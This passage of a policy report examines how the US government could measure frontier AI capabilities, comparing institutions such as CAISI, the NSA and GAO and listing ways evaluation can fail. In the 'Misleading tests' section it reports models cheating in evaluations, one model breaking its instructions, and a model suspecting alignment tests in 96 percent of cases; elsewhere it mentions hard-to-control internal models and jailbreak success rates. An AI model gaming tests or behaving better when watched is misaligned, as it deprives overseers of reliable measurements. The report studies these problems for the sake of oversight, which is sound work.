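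Neither change would give the public any information. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Publishing a hacking benchmark would ruin it, but NIST's face recognition tests show that an agency can publish methods and scores while keeping the test material secret. The government could do the same and publish the date of each test, the number of models above the threshold and a rough score for each.

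Outside research also suffers without a public channel. Governments disclose little about the AI they use in foreign policy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened almost 80,000 papers and found only 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy. It suggests giving outside researchers secure access, releasing redacted documents, and using invented scenarios to test the same skills without revealing secrets. These remedies would also suit a classified benchmark.

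### Forecasts and plans

No American agency has to publish AI forecasts with probabilities and then score them. Buying forecasts from a public site is a partial substitute. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2021 analysis that found users of the forecasting site Metaculus had expected AI advances too early. By 2025, respondents to Epoch's survey were underestimating AI progress in hacking. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, an agency can't simply correct for other forecasters' errors and needs a record of its own.

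In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should rely less on forecasts, because ranking threats by likelihood fails for new dangers. Influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease that spread from people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The British assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

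Their alternative is to start with a wide set of scenarios and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. The scenarios cover four threats: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, they combine three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios per threat and 32 in all. For each scenario, raters judge whether a government power, such as shutting down a data centre, would apply, could be ready in time and has any substitute. Powers that help in many scenarios take priority.

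In a pilot, the powers to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for choosing priorities. If that result held up, a government could start preparing before experts agreed on the odds. But the pilot team did the ratings itself, covered only 13 of 65 powers, and rated each at most twice. A full exercise would need more than 2,000 judgements. For loss of control, some scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 powers, so the ranking offered little help in choosing between powers.

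Planning complements forecasts more than it replaces them. It can show that nobody has the legal power to order a cloud company to shut down a runaway model, but not whether to fix that this year or in five years. A forecast of when models could copy themselves to rented computers would help with that decision.

### An official who has to answer

Tests can show that an AI system has passed a danger level without anyone being required to act. Transformer reports that no federal official or AI company is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so its findings reach the Prime Minister, but this arrangement lasts only as long as the appointment.

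Mengesha and colleagues argue that a state should settle who will act, and with what authority and money, well before a threshold is crossed. They also warn that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block any response. Britain's inflation target avoids both problems. When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 percent target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and saying what the Bank will do. The rule is hard to dispute because its trigger is a published number, and easy to obey because it requires only an explanation.

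An AI version could require the national cyber director to reply in writing whenever a model passed a set score on a named test. The director could decide to do nothing but would have to give reasons.

### Which institution should do it?

| Home | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency (CAISI at NIST) | Voluntary agreements with companies | Publishes its methods, but answers to the Commerce Secretary | A week to a month per model |
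| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Up to 30 days before release, plus secret intelligence | Sets and applies its own standard | Probably fast, but the public sees nothing |
| Legislative office (GAO or a revived OTA) | Must ask agencies and companies for data | Outside the executive branch, but exposed to budget fights | Months to years |
| Contracted research centre | Whatever its sponsor can obtain | Takes no money from developers, but needs the sponsor's contract | 12 to 18 months to set up, then fast |

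CAISI has the best record of timely published tests, but its independence is weak. Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the Commerce Department, which houses it, exists partly to promote American business. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, or to State or the Pentagon. A move would change which Cabinet secretary could interfere. Making CAISI a separate agency might not protect it much either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies generally.

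A contracted centre gives testers some independence from politicians, but that independence can shrink. The Energy Department, for example, tightened its supervision of its laboratories after complaints about management, and then faced complaints of micromanagement.

A legislative office can check someone else's work well, as GAO did with the sales forecasts behind the computer export limits, but OTA's record shows that it is badly placed to test models itself. The best arrangement is probably for CAISI to test models and publish the results, the NSA to handle classified hacking tests, and GAO to audit both each year.

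### One year of a working system

If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million in the President's request, it could pay for about 60 people. Around 25 could write tests, 15 could run them and interpret the results, 8 could write reports and forecasts, 5 could handle classified work and relations with companies, and 7 could manage and support the rest.

In January the agency publishes its list of tests, the score on each that triggers a warning, and the results for current leading models. From then on it tests every model that might set a new record, American or foreign, within 14 days of getting it.

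A two-page bulletin comes out on the 15th of each month with results up to the end of the previous month. It gives the best score for each skill, how far the best Chinese and open-weight models trail, and any corrections to earlier figures. Because the bulletin takes half a month to produce and comes out monthly, its evidence is one month old on average. If capability doubles every five months, the best systems will be about 1.15 times as capable as those in the bulletin.

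Results for individual models take longer to appear. Testing takes 14 days, the wait for the end of the month averages 15 days, and publication takes another 15. The total of about 44 days is too slow for a warning, so a dangerous result needs its own notice.

In April, a company hands over a new model 30 days before release. By day 14, the model has completed a full attack on a defended test network in six of ten attempts, above the warning level of five. The agency checks the result for three days and sends a secret notice to the national cyber director on day 17. The director has ten days to reply, which leaves three days before release to warn utilities or ask the company to wait. A two-week deadline would have ended the day after release. When the model comes out, the agency publishes a short version of the notice with the score and the director's reply.

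In July the best score on the software test passes 80 percent. The reserve test comes into use, and for three months the bulletin prints results from both.

The March, June, September and December bulletins each include 25 forecasts, due six months later. The yearly synthesis covers evidence up to the end of January and is published at the end of March, before the armed services committees usually write their defence bill. The first edition can include scores for the 50 forecasts already due. Each later edition can include scores for 100, enough to judge calibration.

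The synthesis will be eight months old on average, and a capability that doubles every five months triples in that time. This delay is acceptable because the bulletin provides the current numbers. The synthesis covers things that change more slowly, such as which tests proved misleading, how companies and agencies use AI, and which powers the government lacks. GAO's audit can appear alongside the synthesis.

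ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported in November that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so Congress would need to write the publication dates and the right to publish into law.

### Objections

$27 million is about 2 percent of NIST's main research account. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70 percent of that account between projects, so they could find much of the money without a new appropriation. That would take money from other laboratories, and some of their measurement work may be just as valuable. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could donate to NIST's work. But a tester that relied on donations from AI companies would lose much of the credibility that justified having a public one.

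Companies have a stronger complaint about secrecy. An unreleased model and the details of its training are among their most valuable assets, and a government office holding several companies' secrets is an obvious target for theft. Mulani and Whittlestone would restrict full reports to a few trusted officials and agree with companies on who else may see each item. But Stein and colleagues warn that in other industries where governments promised full confidentiality, commercial interests sometimes conflicted with public safety. A reasonable rule would keep training methods and test material confidential permanently, but safety scores only until the model is released.

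The strongest objection to building this capacity in government is that private evaluators already measure AI capabilities well. METR and Epoch AI publish quickly and can pay more than the civil service. IFP accepts that industry is already good at measuring general ability, and would assign few CAISI staff to it. Whittlestone and Clark also expected governments to contract out some of the measuring.

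The private market is only partly independent and may not last. The Federation of American Scientists objects that AI companies still test their own products or choose the outside firm that does. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay them from industry fees. The draft Great American AI Act would instead require large developers to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. Those auditors would check that a company had followed its own safety framework, which they could do without measuring what its models can do.

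A government could buy general measurements from private testers and use its own staff to test for hacking and biological weapons capabilities, where good tests depend on classified knowledge. It would still need enough experts to tell whether a contractor's results were sound. The clearinghouse would make those contractors more independent, but companies would join it by choice, so a company with an embarrassing model could stay out. The Pentagon could change that by accepting only the clearinghouse's auditors for the assessments of its own AI systems that the law requires by 2028.

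## How can that capacity fail?

An agency with enough money, good access to models and a clear legal duty could still stop being useful. The failures below are ordered by strength of evidence rather than by danger, from the best documented to the least: closure and neglect, misleading tests, empty reporting, political control, companies hiding their best models, and incentives to exaggerate or reassure. Hidden models could do more harm than a closure, but outsiders know much less about them.

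### Closure and neglect

Closures are easy to document because governments usually announce them. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, and in 2025 the Trump administration closed or dispersed several bodies that studied future trends or investigated past failures. In January the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks. In August the Director of National Intelligence closed the group that wrote *Global Trends*.

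In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that had compared the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals since 1973. The Pentagon reassigned the staff, and Hegseth asked for a plan to rebuild the office around his own priorities. The office had serious critics, including Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had complained for years that it paid for contracts that had little to do with net assessment. But much of the office's value came from people who had followed the same rivals for a long time, and a rebuilt office might lack that experience.

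The National Climate Assessment is a better test of whether a legal mandate protects an assessment. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the government to produce one at least every four years. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the nearly 400 experts working on the sixth edition, and by July the website that hosted the earlier editions was offline. The fifth edition came out in November 2023, so the sixth is due by November 2027. The act doesn't require outside scientists to write it, so a few officials could produce a much thinner document and still meet the deadline.

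An earlier administration missed the deadline altogether. The first assessment came out in November 2000, so the next was due in November 2004. GAO reported in April 2005 that the government had not produced it. Environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge in California ordered the government to publish an assessment by the end of May 2008. It did so, three and a half years late. An AI capability that doubles every five months would grow more than 300-fold in that time.

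The judge could enforce the climate law because it contained a deadline, so an AI mandate should have one too. It also needs a faster remedy than a lawsuit. Congress could order GAO to notify the committees within two weeks of a missed bulletin, and could set money aside for an outside body, such as the National Academies, to produce the next one.

An assessment body can also fail through neglect, which attracts less attention than closure. A third of CAISI's money for fiscal 2026 came from a loan, so its budget will shrink when the loan runs out unless Congress replaces that money. CAISI has also lost staff and has had no permanent director since July.

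### Misleading tests

A well-funded agency can still publish misleading scores if a model saw test tasks during training, and researchers can measure the effect. Suppose a model can solve 44 percent of a benchmark's tasks without having seen the answers, but saw a fifth of the tasks, with answers, during training. It will score about 55 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.44). If all the tasks are equally hard, its odds of success appear to rise from 0.79 to 1.23, which adds 78 points on CAISI's scale. The best American models gained roughly 57 points a month in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the leak would hide about six weeks of the model's lag on that benchmark. The effect on an overall score would be smaller if the other benchmarks were clean.

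Saturation also hides differences between models when a test is small. One of CAISI's mathematics sets has only 30 problems. A model that solves 99 percent of such problems has about four times the odds of success of one that solves 96 percent, but the weaker model would have about a 40 percent chance of tying or beating the stronger one in a single run.

Cheating is harder to correct because the answers look right. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks but also broke its instructions in separate evaluations. UK AISI had already found cheating in all its own evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer file hasn't shown that it can find the software flaw, though getting around a restriction is also a useful hacking skill. Testers should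 therefore read the records of successful attempts and publish scores with and without the cheating runs.

Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than they would elsewhere. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

### Reports that inform nobody

An agency can also keep reporting without telling anyone anything useful. In 2014 The Washington Post counted 4,291 reports that Congress expected that year from 466 federal agencies and non-profit groups. No committee can read that many closely, and an agency that expects no readers has little reason to do the work well.

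GAO's audits of the computer export limits and the Pentagon's technology list show two ways a mandated report can fail to serve its purpose. Officials may submit the report but leave out the hard part, or they may stop doing the work even though it is still required.

These audits cover single programmes, so they can't show how common the problem is. The best figures on unread reports come from outside Congress. World Bank researchers found in 2014 that about 31 percent of the bank's policy reports had never been downloaded and almost 87 percent had never been cited. Reports to Congress may be read more often, because someone asked for each of them, or less often, because that person may since have left.

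The obvious remedy is an expiry date. A 1995 law ended many recurring reports to Congress after four years unless Congress chose to keep them. As a result, the Federal Reserve's duty to report twice a year on monetary policy lapsed in 2000, although the report was one of the most closely followed in Washington. Congress restored the duty later that year.

A better test is whether anyone must use the report. Requiring an official to answer each warning in writing, a duty like the Bank of England governor's, ensures that at least one person reads it. Congress could also require each edition to begin by scoring the last edition's forecasts, which an agency can't do by copying the previous year's text.

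### Political control: CAISI in 2026

Without closing an agency, officials can control it by choosing its head and deciding what it publishes. CAISI's year includes examples of both, though the evidence is much firmer for some events than for others.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce drops Collin Burns as director within days and appoints Chris Fall | A Commerce official |
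| May | Commerce removes details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website | Press report |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports an order to pause public reports | Unnamed sources |
| 30 June | Senator Ted Budd asks for publication to resume | Published letter |
| 20 July | Commerce confirms that Fall is resigning | Named spokespeople |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that staff were asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

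Burns had worked as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Commerce chose Fall while Burns was still onboarding. According to Transformer, the White House intervened four days into Burns's tenure, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. If that is right, officials rejected the head of a testing agency partly because of a quarrel with one of the companies it tests.

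Fall left after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as acting head. Sixteen weeks later, CAISI still had no permanent director.

The pause on publication came a week after Trump signed the executive order that set up the classified hacking benchmark. Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to hold back its public reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account. They worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing internally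 and sharing results with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The security argument has some merit for detailed public reports, which could show attackers which model to use and what to ask it, but it is much weaker for a score alone. UK AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, and developers publish their own test results. The pause was also supposed to last only while officials implemented the order. They finished the order's framework for voluntary testing in August, but by early December CAISI had published no assessment devoted to an American model.

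Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted the need for secrecy and supported the NSA's role, but his letter asked for CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He sent copies to the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA, among others. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 seventeen days later, but nobody has shown that the letter was the reason.

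#### Did CAISI stop publishing?

The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but that is not literally true. NIST's list of updates includes assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all published after the June instruction, followed by two documents on method. One is about measuring how much AI improves people's performance, and the other is about responding to incidents during training and testing.

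All three assessments were of Chinese models, so the instruction probably either applied only to American models or let officials clear the Chinese ones. Either way, it would have changed little of what CAISI published, because the evaluations since September 2025 had already been of Chinese models. CAISI published three times in the eight months before the instruction and three times in the three months after it.

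CAISI's last assessment was 52 days old when the Associated Press story came out, a much shorter gap than the 140 days between December and May. The reporter may have been describing the instruction rather than CAISI's output, or only CAISI's work on American models.

The reports still included American models' scores for comparison. The July report on GLM-5.2 named Claude Mythos Preview, but six days later the text of the Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI gave American results only as averages for the most capable models. That could reflect the new limits or simply how two institutes wrote a joint report in a week. UK AISI compared open models with named American ones the same month.

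The public's main loss is therefore probably the reports on American models that CAISI might have published, and outsiders can't know how many there would have been. None of these accounts describes officials changing a result.

#### Does closeness to the White House help?

The evidence for CAISI's reporting line is the weakest in the table. The two former officials did not want to be named, and the story does not identify the White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That response doesn't establish that CAISI reports to the force.

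Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might mute or alter findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view is plausible, because CAISI did not have much influence when it was further from the President. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders had more influence on it.

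But access to powerful people can disappear when they leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, had already moved to an advisory council and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. CAISI's regular budget was still $10 million in November. Closeness to powerful people need not prevent publication. UK AISI publishes regularly even though its chief technology officer advises the Prime Minister.

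The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June, would make CAISI harder to abolish quietly, but it would not stop officials from replacing the director or holding back a report. To protect publication, a law would need to require CAISI to send every completed assessment to Congress within a set number of days, publish at least the scores, and explain any omissions.

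Joint testing offers an easier protection, because an instruction to CAISI alone can't keep results secret once UK AISI has them too. But this depends on British access to the models, which the White House interrupted for 17 days in September.

### Models that testers can't see

An independent agency can publish only what it can find out. CAISI downloaded and tested GLM-5.2, and CAISI's full report lists only one other source, the developer's own published results. CAISI can't download closed American models, so it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies for access.

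Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have had less access or fewer people. It may also have found problems that the companies did not credit to it.

The larger gap is between the models companies release and those they use internally. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models had been hard to control in internal tests. The report relies partly on employees' accounts, and outsiders can't check it.

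An unseen model adds to the age of information. If the best internal model is L months ahead of the best one the agency can test, the average age becomes P + R/2 + L, where P is the production time and R the reporting interval. The monthly bulletin described in the previous section has evidence one month old on average. With a doubling time of five months, different values of L give these results:

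| Internal lead (L) | Effective age | Growth in capability since the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 month | 1.15 times |
| 2 months | 3 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 7 months | 2.6 times |

By the time Anthropic released a public version of Claude Mythos Preview in the second week of June 2026, anyone who judged the frontier by public models would have been at least two months behind. Anthropic had announced the model in April but gave it only to a limited group while it prepared a version with more safeguards. This gave defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that the early users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The true lag was longer than two months because Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

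With a six-month lead, cutting the bulletin's average age from one month to two weeks would reduce the factor only from about 2.6 to about 2.5. The agency would gain much more by testing models when companies first use them internally. It could ask each company every month for its best internal model's score on a few agreed tests, then send its own staff to repeat a sample. A company could still choose which model to report, so Congress would have to define the duty to cover any model whose output the company relied on for its own research.

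### Incentives to exaggerate or reassure

This failure comes last because motives are hard to prove, but the missile gap of the late 1950s is a good illustration. American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25.

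The armed services' estimates tended to match their interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. This pattern could reflect deliberate exaggeration or honest disagreement among people with little evidence and different perspectives.

Companies have similar incentives when they report on their rivals. Fasano and colleagues found that attackers using simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. They have one on GLM-5.3's hacking ability, where CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, and Japan's tests both found large gains. CAISI had noted of GLM-5.2 that anyone who runs an open-weight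 model can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. If CAISI stopped publishing, the public would have to rely more on what competitors say about each other.

A low assessment result can mislead as badly as an exaggerated one. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported a reassuring result for Kimi K3, the best open-weight model then available: it had not reached the final stage of a software attack in any of 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 launched 22 days later, and Fasano and colleagues judged that it could build complete attacks on its own. Its weights were public by the end of August, and CAISI's assessment of it came about three weeks after that.

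The July finding was accurate, and the two institutes called it preliminary. But anyone who concluded from it that open-weight models were not yet a serious threat would have been wrong within about five weeks. The same assessment found that four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. That was a better clue for defenders, who could expect an open-weight model to follow within months.

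An agency that reports a low score should therefore also forecast when a comparable model will pass the danger level, and give a probability. It should state how hard its testers tried to get the best from the model, because a weak attempt produces a low score. Grading the forecasts against later results would discourage both exaggeration and false reassurance.
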